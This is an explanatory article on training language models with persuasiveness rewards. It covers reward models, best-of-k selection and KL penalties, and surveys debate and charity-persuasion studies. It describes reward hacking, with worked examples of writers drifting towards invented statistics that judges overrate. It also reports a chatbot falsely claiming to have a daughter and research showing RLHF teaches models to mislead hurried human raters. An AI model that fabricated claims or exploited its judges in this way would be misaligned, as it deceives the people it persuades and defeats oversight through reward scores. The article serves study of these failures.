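# Training argument-writing models on persuasiveness rewards

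## How a persuasiveness score becomes a training reward

A language model can learn to write persuasive arguments in much the same way it learns to write good summaries or helpful replies. The model being trained, called the writer, produces text. A judge, which can be a small classifier, another language model, or a person, then gives the text a score that represents how convincing it is. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, and the score used for this is called a persuasiveness reward. The person or model whose belief the writer tries to change is called the receiver.

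Models that write persuasively have ordinary uses. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lists price negotiation, charity appeals and wellness programmes among the places where language models already persuade people. Training on persuasiveness is contentious because convincing text and true text only partly overlap, and researchers disagree about which the training mostly produces. Much of that disagreement depends on two engineering choices: what the judge's score measures and how strongly the training optimizes for it.

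### Where the scores come from

People can rate how convincing an argument is, say from 1 to 6, but some raters favour high numbers and others middling ones, and a single rater's scores drift over time. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, point out that having raters compare two arguments avoids both problems and takes less effort.

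*Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) introduced the dataset whose pattern later datasets followed. Habernal and Gurevych sorted comments from two debate websites into 32 topics, each a question plus a side ("Should physical education be mandatory in schools?", yes). From each topic they drew 25 to 35 arguments and paired every argument with every other, which gave 16,927 pairs. They kept both arguments in a pair on the same side because a reader who compares an argument for atheism with one for Christianity will have trouble setting aside their own beliefs. Five crowdworkers judged each pair and wrote a short reason for each choice. About 16,000 pairs remained after the least reliable labels were dropped.

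In one of those pairs, the first argument is that 112,000 people have died so far in 2011 for lack of physical activity, and it ends in four exclamation marks. The second is that some children, especially the rich children of rich parents, understand nothing except physical education. Four of the five workers preferred the first, and one explained that it "uses statistics". The figure may have a source, but the workers had no reason to look for one, since they had been instructed to be objective, to keep their own position out of it and not to judge the truth of the proposition. Those instructions are sensible for a study of convincingness, but when the labels become a training reward, a made-up statistic can earn the same label as a real one.

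Such labels can be turned into a score only if they are roughly consistent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores for the three arguments will fit those preferences. Habernal and Gurevych checked for such cycles and found few once they set ties aside. In a typical topic, they had to discard about 35 of 400 pairs to get a clean ordering. They still called the ordering a working hypothesis, rightly, because discarding those pairs was part of what made the data consistent.

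This design was still in use in 2025, when annotators for *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* read pairs of texts on the same topic with the same stance and chose the more convincing one or declared a tie.

### From pairs to a single number

Training needs a score for one argument at a time, and the labels only rank arguments against each other. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each argument has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a reader preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

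P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With equal strengths the chance is 50%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%.

To build a reward model, engineers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the labelled pairs with the loss

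loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the preferred argument 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred argument 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the weights change much more. After training on thousands of pairs, the model can score arguments that nobody has labelled.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a given prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains. A score of 3 on school uniforms therefore need not mean the same thing as a score of 3 on plastic bottles. The scores also lose information about disagreement. If half the readers prefer an argument based on statistics and the other half prefer one based on stories, the model gives both arguments the same score, which doesn't show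 that there were two audiences. Simpson and Gurevych use the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry that explicitly treats disagreement between annotators as random noise.

On topics kept out of training, Habernal and Gurevych's two classifiers picked the more convincing argument 76% and 78% of the time, against about 93% for a competent human annotator. Current language models process text far better than those 2016 classifiers, but a judge built on one would still be predicting the same labels of which argument is more convincing.

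### Three kinds of reward

Papers on persuasion training use the word "reward" for at least three different quantities.

A *predicted convincingness rating* comes from a judge trained on data like the above. A well-known example is the scorer from Project Debater, IBM's debating system. IBM closed public access to it in 2024, and Zelch, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater*, rebuilt it from the published training data, which covers arguments on 71 topics, with ten annotators for each argument. According to Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus (2024), in *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment*, the annotators were asked whether they would recommend using the argument in a speech. The scorer is BERT, an early language model, fitted to predict a value between 0 and 1. Both the original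 and the rebuilt version correlate with the human scores at about 0.53, so their predictions account for a little over a quarter of the variation in those scores. Zelch and colleagues also found that both versions have trouble recognising sentences that contain no argument, probably because the training data held none. This is a risk when training a writing model against such a judge, because training will lead the model to produce text unlike anything in the judge's training data.

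This kind of reward records which text a reader found stronger or would recommend to a speaker. Readers can answer either question without changing their minds, so the reward doesn't measure whether anyone's view changed. In Habernal and Gurevych's data, two thirds of the workers had no view on the topic to begin with.

A *general human-preference score* uses the same mathematics but is based on a broader question. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, trained a reward model on some 64,000 such comparisons, then used it to train a summariser. The labellers could check each summary against the post, so accuracy was part of what they judged. A reader of a free-standing argument usually has nothing to check it against. Even with summaries, labellers can judge something other than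 what the researchers intended. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labellers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. They responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and constant monitoring. A preference score for arguments has the same problem, and it mixes persuasiveness with clarity, politeness and whatever else people like in a reply.

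The third kind, *measured belief shift*, dispenses with ratings. The receiver states a belief before and after reading, and the difference is the reward. Wei and colleagues built a game from criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The writer plays the prosecutor and works from a fixed list of evidence. The receiver, a second language model, plays a juror and reports a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The reward is

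final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only encourages well-formed output. A "stubborn" juror starts at 0.1, so a prosecutor who brings it to 0.9 earns 0.8. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and can never yield more than half a point.

Belief shift is the most direct of the three, but it doesn't measure whether the evidence supports a conviction. Accuracy can affect the reward only through the juror's own scepticism. Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 games and found that larger shifts were associated both with honest methods, such as logical appeal, and with misrepresenting the evidence. The reward doesn't distinguish between them. It also depends on who the receiver is, and there is a separate dispute over whether model receivers, often with written personas, are a fair stand-in for people.

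Ivanova and colleagues use a taxonomy from argument scholarship that separates three qualities. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion, reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue and stands up to counter-arguments, and effective if it persuades its audience. Persuasiveness rewards measure only effectiveness. Good premises make an argument more effective to the extent that the audience notices them.

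### Applying the pressure

Suppose a writer has to argue that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre and, unrealistically, can produce only three arguments. Argument A explains in plain terms that drivers delay one another. Argument B adds a figure from the background notes the writer received. Argument C has a more striking figure, which the writer made up. The judge gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2. Before training, the writer produces A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. These scores and percentages are invented, but the physical-education pair would lead us to expect this ordering.

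The least invasive method, best-of-k selection, leaves the writer model's weights unchanged. The model produces k candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each draw is argument A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 or C with probability 0.1, and that C scores highest and A lowest. With k = 4, the system keeps A only if all four draws are A, which happens 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time. It keeps A or B if no draw is C, which happens 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. That leaves 53% for B and 34% for C. In general, the chance of keeping a given argument is the chance that a random draw scores no higher than it, raised to the power k, minus the chance that a random draw scores strictly lower, also raised to the power k. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this rule in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

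| Argument | Score | Original writer | Best of 4 | Best of 12 | KL optimum, β = 1 | KL optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain reasoning | 0 | 60% | 13% | 0.2% | 28% | 7% |
| B, supplied figure | 1 | 30% | 53% | 28% | 38% | 27% |
| C, invented figure | 2 | 10% | 34% | 72% | 34% | 66% |

(The last two columns belong to policy-gradient training, which comes below.)

How far has selection moved the writer? The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. Take a text that the new process produces, ask how many times more likely it is now than under the original writer, take the logarithm, and average over texts. The unit is the nat. For best-of-k there is a ceiling that does not depend on the judge at all:

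KL ≤ ln k − (k − 1)/k

Suppose every possible text is ranked by score and given a position u between 0 and 1, so that the original writer draws u evenly. The best of k draws has density k·u^(k−1), and the average logarithm of that density is ln k − (k − 1)/k. The ceiling is therefore about 1.57 nats for k = 12 and 2.05 for k = 20, so a typical selected text is at most about five or eight times more likely than it was before, respectively. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had quoted as exact, is an upper bound and can be far too high when the writer has few distinct outputs. In the toy example, the true figure for k = 12 is 1.38. The bound is close to exact when k is modest and every output is very improbable, as with an argument several sentences long.

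Selection gets expensive quickly. Moving the writer by 10 nats would take a k of about 60,000.

In rejection fine-tuning, the writer produces k candidates per prompt, the judge picks the best, and the writer is then trained to imitate the winners, which makes the effect of the selection permanent. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 2 used best-of-k outputs in this way. If the imitation were perfect, one round at k = 12 would give a writer that produces C 72% of the time on its first attempt. Two perfect rounds of best-of-12 are equivalent to a single best-of-144, which makes C almost certain. Real imitation is less exact, but repeated rounds still avoid the need to generate a very large number of candidates per prompt.

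Policy-gradient training, the third method, uses the score as a number, not just to pick winners. The writer produces a text, the judge scores it, and the update makes every word in that text more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Two common algorithms differ mainly in how they set the expected score. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Stiennon and colleagues used, trains a second network to predict it. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Wei and colleagues ran for 100 steps, doesn't use that network. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO samples a group of texts for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each text's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

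Suppose the group is A, A, B and C, with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2. The normalised values are −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51, so the update lowers the probability of A, raises that of B slightly and raises that of C strongly. Scores of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would give the same normalised values. When the judge scores the candidates almost equally, dividing by the small standard deviation makes a slight preference, or a slight error, affect the update as much as a large difference in scores would.

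### What the KL penalty does

Left to run, this process would end with a writer that produces only C. To prevent that, engineers usually charge the writer for moving away from where it started. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(new writer, original writer)

where β sets the price. PPO implementations usually take the charge out of the reward, and GRPO puts it in the loss. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the writer from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Far outside that region a higher score can go with lower true quality, which is known as overoptimisation.

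The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, argument A's weight stays at 0.6, B's rises by a factor of e from 0.3 to 0.82, and C's rises by a factor of e² from 0.1 to 0.74. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.15 gives the 28%, 38% and 34% in the table.

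No other set of probabilities does better. C scores 2 points, but it is now 3.4 times as likely as before, so we subtract a penalty of ln 3.4, or 1.23, which leaves 0.77. B scores 1 point and has a penalty of 0.23, which also leaves 0.77. A scores 0, but it has become less likely, which adds 0.77. Since all three have the same net score, shifting a little probability from one to another gains nothing.

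*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the original writer as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In persuasion training, the writer's existing habits of accuracy are part of the prior, and enough reward can outweigh them. The original odds of C against A were one to six. They become slightly better than even at β = 1 and nine to one at β = 0.5. The KL penalty is the same for a fabrication as for any other text whose probability has risen by the same factor.

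Training runs only approximate this optimum, because they stop after a set number of steps and GRPO's rescaling makes a given β restrain the model more on some prompts than on others. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation, has the same optimum but trains the writing model directly on labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It could therefore use a dataset of convincingness comparisons unchanged.

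How much the judge's mistakes affect the result also depends on the method. Suppose the judge overrates the invented figure and gives C a score of 5 instead of 2. Best-of-4 selection still returns C 34% of the time, because it uses only the ranking and C already ranked first. Under the KL penalty with β = 1, C's share rises from 34% to 91%.

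## The case that training on persuasiveness improves arguments

People who build these systems can answer critics who worry about cases like that invented figure by arguing that most of what makes an argument convincing is harmless or good. Readers care whether an argument sticks to the question, is easy to follow, and deals with the objection they already had. Those qualities are hard to put into a formula, but readers recognise them consistently enough for a model to learn from their judgements, as Habernal and Gurevych's classifiers showed. A score learned this way should reflect aspects of good writing that no list of rules would capture.

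The case also has an economic version. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trace a dispute about persuasion dating to the 1920s. Writers such as Walter Lippmann saw persuasion as manipulation by elites, while others, including the public-relations man Edward Bernays and the economist George Stigler, held that even a biased speaker supplies useful information. Someone promoting a policy has a reason to find facts in its favour, and listeners who know the speaker is biased can take that into account. On this view, training a model to persuade partly trains it to provide useful information.

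The results also take little compute to achieve. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters that shifted the stated opinions of other models further than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o did. The training took roughly 22 hours (200 steps of about 400 seconds each) on five workstation graphics cards.

How strongly this evidence supports the claim that the *arguments* improved depends on what each team rewarded and who judged the results. Several of the systems cited for this claim were trained without any reward for persuasion.

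### Rewards for good manners

In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) built PersRFI, a chatbot they describe as the first persuasive dialogue system based on reinforcement learning. It asked crowdworkers to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The system started as two GPT-2 models fine-tuned on about a thousand conversations in which one person asked another for a donation. At each turn of those conversations, the system generated ten candidate replies. A candidate scored −2 if it repeated or contradicted what came before, 2 if it did neither, and 3 if it also used a persuasion strategy such as an emotional appeal. The human persuader's actual reply scored 10. In live conversations, the system filtered out repetitive and inconsistent candidates, then chose among the rest with a classifier trained on three hours of one expert's choices.

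Fifty people talked to each version, rated it and entered a donation in private. Users gave the full system 2.98 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 2.72 for the same system without reinforcement learning. But the version without reinforcement learning raised more money, $0.62 per person against $0.53, and 72% of its users donated, against 61%. Neither difference is strong evidence, because the samples were small (the gap in donors is five or six people) and Shi and colleagues ran significance tests only against an older baseline.

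Shi and colleagues had first tried a reward closer to persuasiveness, which the writer received for candidates that the expert-trained classifier selected. The classifier was right 79% of the time but favoured common sentences, and they dropped the idea after the writer ended up producing such sentences all the time. The reward they kept could also encourage false claims. In one of their showcase conversations, the chatbot falsely tells a donor "I have a daughter myself". They list this line under "personal story", one of the strategies that the extra point was meant to encourage.

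Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, rewarded civility. Their model took abusive or incoherent posts from online debates and rewrote them. In one example from an abortion debate, the rewrite keeps the original's analogy with a broken arm but drops the capital letters and the suggestion that anyone who disagrees needs a psychiatrist. The reward was

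α × similarity to the original + (1 − α) × appropriateness

with an automatic measure for similarity and a classifier trained on human labels for appropriateness. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four versions with different weights, using PPO. They then had native English speakers compare the rewrites in pairs, along with those of the untrained model and of five people hired for the job.

The version rewarded for appropriateness alone ranked best of the six by a wide margin, with an average rank of 1.89, against 3.18 for the human rewrites and 4.32 for the untrained model. This is the best human evidence that the builders have, because people preferred the rewrites of a model trained on a classifier's score to those written by people. But the winning version also preserved the least of the original meaning, scoring 2.65 out of 5 with annotators, against 3.48 for the human rewrites. Some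 of its rewrites reversed the author's stance, occasionally by changing a single word such as "not" to "is". The version that preserved meaning best ranked last. Ziegenbein and colleagues say they took the reader's side rather than the writer's, which is reasonable for moderating a forum. Still, these changes in stance weaken the evidence that training improves an argument, since the preferred version sometimes argues for a different position.

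### Modelling the opponent

The reward in ToMAP does measure belief shift. The name stands for "theory of mind augmented persuader", theory of mind being the ability to work out what someone else thinks. A writer model and a receiver model discuss a contested claim, such as that a $15 minimum wage will raise unemployment, and each speaks three times. The receiver's instructions make it start out opposed. After each of its replies, the receiver reports how far it agrees with the claim on a five-step scale from 0 to 4. Language models will sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite, so Han and colleagues ask about both and combine the answers:

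S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

A receiver that partly disagrees with the claim (1) and partly agrees with its opposite (3) has S = 0.25. The reward for a single turn is then

- (S after − S before) / (1 − S before), if S rose
- (S after − S before) / S before, if S fell

When S rises, the writer's reward is the fraction of the remaining disagreement that it removed. Moving a receiver from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.33, while moving one from 0.75 to 1 earns a full point, although both are rises of 0.25. Han and colleagues reason that a receiver who mostly agrees is harder to move further. The normalisation also removes a ceiling in the Old Bailey game, where a writer could gain at most half a point from a neutral juror. Each turn is rewarded only for the shift that directly follows it, because training on whole conversations proved too difficult. A turn therefore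 earns nothing for laying the groundwork for a later one. Small additional terms penalise bad formatting, repetition and excessive length.

The writer gets its picture of the receiver's beliefs from the prompt. It first lists reasons why someone might hold the opposite view and keeps three. A small separate classifier then reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the receiver believes each one. In an argument against having a US vice-president, for example, the prompt might list the receiver as fairly sure that the country needs a designated successor (7 out of 8) but undecided about the value of a casting vote in the Senate (4 out of 8). The writer can then choose which of these beliefs to focus on. The classifier picks the exact step on the five-step scale 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 20% for guessing.

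Han and colleagues trained the writer with PPO and set the KL penalty coefficient, β, to 0.001, which is very low. By the formula for the optimum in the previous section, a reward advantage of just 0.01 would multiply the odds of one text over another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The writer stayed close to its original behavior mostly because training stopped after 200 steps.

The table gives the average shift in S, in percentage points, over three sets of debate topics. All training was against Qwen2.5-7B. "Plain RL" means the same reward without the information about the opponent.

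| Writer | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3B, plain RL | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen 3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3B, plain RL | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3B, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |

The reinforcement learning clearly has an effect. When Han and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen writer the same information about its opponent, its score against Qwen2.5-7B did not improve (8.2 against 8.4). Their simple form of rejection fine-tuning, which trained the writer on its own successful conversations, added less than a point on average.

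Han and colleagues had GPT-4o label the tactics in each text. Compared with the untrained model, ToMAP more often looked for common ground, made concessions and answered objections in advance. It relied less on rhetorical devices and on appeals to what everyone else thinks. This is the most direct support in either belief-shift paper for the idea that the reward improves the arguments and not only the scores.

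However, the comparison leaves out the plain-RL writer, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of knowing the opponent's objections. Han and colleagues do report that plain RL's output was more repetitive late in training, despite the penalty. When they extended conversations to ten turns, its gains levelled off and then shrank. By the tenth turn, ToMAP was 10.6 points ahead of plain RL and 11.9 ahead of the untrained model, so training on the reward without a model of the opponent had gained only about one point.

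### Persuasion as choosing what to reveal

Cheng and You start from Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which persuasion needs no deception. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set it out in 2011. In their theory, a sender chooses what a receiver will find out, and the receiver updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

Suppose 20% of a garage's used cars are sound, and a buyer will take a car only if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. If the garage reveals nothing, it sells nothing. If it reveals the condition of every car, it sells the 20% that are sound. It can do better by announcing a lenient inspection that passes every sound car and a quarter of the bad ones. Then 40% of the cars pass, and the buyer takes any of them because half are sound. The garage sells twice as many cars as it would by revealing every car's condition, without lying and with the buyer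 knowing exactly how lenient the inspection is.

In general, the sender solves

maximise the average of v(belief), subject to: average belief = prior belief

where v is the sender's payoff when the receiver holds a given belief. The constraint says that good news in some cases has to be paid for with bad news in others. Here the buyer's belief is 50% for the cars that pass and 0% for the rest, which still averages 20%. To find the best possible result, plot v against the belief and stretch a string over the top of the graph. The garage's payoff is 0 below a belief of 50% and 1 from there on, so the string runs straight from 0 up to 1 at the 50% mark. At the prior of 20% its height is 0.4.

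To turn this into a training task, Cheng and You took claims from debate websites and earlier persuasion research. The writer was Llama-3.2-3B, and the receiver was the larger Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights stayed fixed. The receiver's action was its position on a seven-point scale from strongly oppose to strongly support. The writer's reward was the payoff from that position minus the payoff expected from the receiver's prior belief. They trained the writer on about 2,700 examples, once with PPO and once with GRPO.

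The training setup leaves out much of the theory. The garage commits in advance to an inspection that depends on the real condition of the cars, but the writer makes no such commitment. Its prompt contains a claim to argue for and a statement that it knows the true state of the world. For a claim such as "smartphones should not be banned for under-16s", no true state is recorded for the message to depend on. Cheng and You present their framework as truthful persuasion, but the reward does not enforce truthfulness.

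The constraint on averages also makes the results harder to interpret. If a receiver's rating tracks its belief and its prior is sound, no sender can raise its average rating beyond the slack from rounding to seven steps. A writer that argues for every claim and raises average support must therefore be either correcting a receiver that started out too doubtful or moving one that fails to allow for the writer's bias. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational receivers. They don't try to separate these two explanations, although the first would count as informing the receiver and the second would not.

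The gains are modest. Over three rounds, the average shift rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points with either algorithm, equivalent to one claim in six moving up an extra step. With a single message, it rose from −0.01 to 0.03. The 3B writer's three-round result after training is close to that of a 70-billion-parameter model not trained for the task (0.44). DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model also not trained for the task, reached 1.27.

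### Skill, or a weakness that models share

A writer might raise its score by exploiting quirks of the one receiver it trains against, but in two studies the gains carried over to other receivers. Cheng and You trained their PPO writer only against Llama, yet its three-round shift rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the training doesn't purely exploit the receiver's architecture. The effect also isn't confined to small, easily persuaded models. Han and colleagues tested their Qwen-based writer on GPT-4o-mini and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither of which was used in training. The average shift rose from 3.3 points without training to 9.8 with plain RL and 11.8 with ToMAP.

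The gain in persuasiveness isn't reliable either. Against Microsoft's Phi-4, plain RL lowered the Qwen-based writer's score from 21.5 points to 16.2, and the trained writer did worse than the untrained model on all three sets of topics. The Llama-based writer, trained with the same reward and the same partner, improved by more than nine points. In one sample debate about the minimum wage, ToMAP moved Qwen towards the claim, left Phi-4 where it was and pushed Llama further away. Some of what the writers learned was specific to their training partner.

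General skill at arguing would explain the part of the gain that transfers to new receivers, but so would a weakness that language models share. These models learn from much of the same text, and their developers refine them with similar methods, so they may well be impressed by the same things. Cheng and You's figures fit this explanation at least as well as they fit general skill. With a single message, training added 0.04 points against the receiver it used and 0.24 against Mistral, a model so easily led that even the untrained writer moved it by 1.21. To show that their writer could anticipate its opponents, Han and colleagues compared the arguments that different models produce for the same position and found them very similar. That similarity helps a writer predict its receiver, but it also means that a new receiver differs less from the training receiver than it appears to.

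People could settle the question, but neither team asked them whether a trained writer's argument had changed their minds or was any good. Han and colleagues had experts read 100 ToMAP conversations and infer how far the receiver agreed by the end. The experts matched the receiver's own report 78% of the time, which shows that its ratings fit what it wrote. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether a receiver's changes of opinion were reasonable. They approved of the direction in 77% to 85% of cases, depending on the round, but the messages in those transcripts came from DeepSeek-R1, not the trained writer. Evidence of how people respond to trained writers' arguments therefore has to come from human trials of other systems.

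### Nobody checked the facts

None of the four teams measured whether the text their trained models wrote was true. Ziegenbein and colleagues say they did not investigate hallucination. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that one of their sample dialogues contains an inaccurate statement and call for more fact-checking. Han and colleagues use a prompt that forbids unverified information, but no term in the reward enforces this, and ToMAP's text in the minimum-wage debate cites unnamed "case studies".

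In one of Cheng and You's transcripts, the receiver accepted statistics that may have been made up. DeepSeek-R1 was arguing that society stigmatises physical violence too much compared with other kinds of harm. It cited a 2017 University of Washington study in which psychological abusers got 30% shorter sentences, and a German school curriculum that cut "bullying stigma" by 40%. The prompt contained only the claim and the conversation so far, so the model either recalled these figures from training or made them up. Cheng and You don't report checking which. The receiver gave a final score of 6 out of 7 and called the sentencing statistics "particularly striking". DeepSeek-R1 had no persuasion training here, but the 3B writer was trained against the same receiver model.

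Another set of transcripts uses the undisputed claim that ice melts when sufficiently heated. The receiver's first response was neutral, which is a reason to doubt that it is a good stand-in for a person. The untrained writer's short explanation left it neutral. The PPO-trained writer wrote a much longer explanation, which included the false statement that the melting point gradually rises as the ice gets hotter. Even so, the receiver's response leaned towards the claim and credited the explanation of melting. The GRPO-trained writer also wrote at length, but without that mistake, and the receiver's response leaned towards the claim in almost the same words. The reward depends only on the receiver's final position, so if its ratings matched its words, the explanation with the mistake earned as much as the one without it.

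## The case that the reward teaches writers to exploit their judges

In the ice example, the mistake may simply not have lowered the writer's reward. Critics of persuasiveness rewards go further and argue that wherever mistakes and fabrications happen to score well, training will steer the writer towards them, even if nobody asked for them and the writer isn't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, where a model gains reward in a way its designers did not intend.

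### Three quantities that come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that a score in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) might represent. True quality is whether the answer is correct and the argument for it is sound, as experts would judge with no time limit. Hurried approval is what one person decides in a few minutes. The trained score is a model's prediction of hurried approval. Developers train on the predictions because a training run needs many thousands of scores, and they collect hurried approval because unhurried experts cost even more.

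In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct. During training, the researchers used a crude score in place of the students' verdicts, under which a program passed if it got through the two simplest tests available. The score's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another. Actual correctness predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49, which fits the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training of this kind.

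Most training on human feedback uses approval as a stand-in for correctness, but a persuasiveness reward makes approval itself the goal. Since Habernal and Gurevych's workers were not judging whether arguments were true, even a perfect prediction of their choices would not measure an argument's true quality.

Before training, the three quantities may agree well enough that their differences don't matter, but strong selection makes them matter. The rebuilt Project Debater scorer correlates at 0.53 with human scores. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, an argument two standard deviations above average on the scorer will be, on average, only 1.06 above average with people. At four standard deviations, the human figure is 2.12. The shortfall, which comes from the scorer's error, therefore doubles from 0.94 to 1.88 as selection gets stronger.

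Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if the judge's errors are only random noise of this sort, a higher score still means better text on average, even though the improvement is disappointing. For quality to fall, the judge must systematically overrate some feature of the text that the writer can produce more of.

### A worked example of drift

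Suppose a writer includes an invented statistic in 10% of its arguments, and the judge scores those arguments exactly one point higher than the rest. By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, the new share of arguments with an invented statistic is

0.1 × exp(1/β) / (0.9 + 0.1 × exp(1/β))

| β (price of moving away) | Odds multiplied by | Share with an invented statistic | KL from the original writer |
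|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats |

The designers in this example asked for convincing arguments and did not ask for made-up figures. But the judge had learned that arguments with figures win comparisons, and the writer already made up figures sometimes.

The last column shows why the penalty is weak here. To make a habit universal, the writer has to diverge from the original writer by the logarithm of one over the habit's original frequency. For a habit that appears in one argument in ten, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The penalty therefore does little to stop existing bad habits from spreading, though it works well against text that the original writer would almost never produce.

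The calculation depends on several assumptions, and each could fail.

The writer has to invent statistics at least occasionally. If it did so once in a million arguments, the share of arguments with invented statistics would be about seven in a million at β = 0.5, and only about 2% even at β = 0.1.

There must also be no honest text that scores as well. Suppose 30% of the original arguments contain a real figure from the writer's notes, 10% contain an invented one, and both kinds get the extra point. At β = 0.1, practically every argument will contain a figure after training, but three quarters of the figures will be real, because training doesn't change the ratio between two kinds of text with the same score. Good source material therefore limits the number of invented figures, although the share of arguments containing one still rises from 10% to 25%.

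An invented statistic raises an argument's score only if the judge fails to notice it, and an average score can hide this gain. Suppose the judge catches a quarter of the arguments with invented statistics and scores them three points below an honest argument, while the rest score one point above it. Arguments with invented statistics then score the same on average as honest ones. At β = 0.5, their share of all arguments would still rise to 38%, because training removes the ones the judge catches and makes the ones it misses more common.

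Finally, the table's results assume that training gets near the optimum, so they show the direction and eventual size of the pressure, not the effect of 100 or 200 steps.

### The curve of rising and falling quality

Gao and colleagues measured how far a writer can be optimised against a judge before further optimisation does harm. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimised a GPT-3-type writer against the small judges and checked the results with the large one. The small judge's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

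With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the large model's score:

- best-of-k selection: true gain = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and b how quickly the judge's errors reduce that benefit. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-k, values invented for easy arithmetic. With 12 candidates, d is about 1.25 and the gain is 0.94. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates it falls to 1.16. Most of the gain comes from the first 12 candidates, and raising it by another third takes more than a hundred times as much computation.

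The reinforcement learning curve bends more slowly, and with a = 1 and b = 0.4 it peaks at about 20 nats with a gain of 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs more KL than selection, both to improve the text and to make it worse. A KL budget that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

They also print a sample of answers to a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten candidates, a small judge scored a sponge highest. Out of 100, it scored a tornado highest, at nearly four times the sponge's score, while a large judge gave the tornado a negative score. Out of 30,000, the small judge's top answer was a pothole, which the large judge also scored higher than the sponge. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only when we average over many questions.

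Larger judges and more comparisons delayed the decline. A writer with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same KL. That is mildly reassuring about stronger writers, but these were 2022 models, and Gao and colleagues expected the pattern might break down once writers could actively manipulate a judge.

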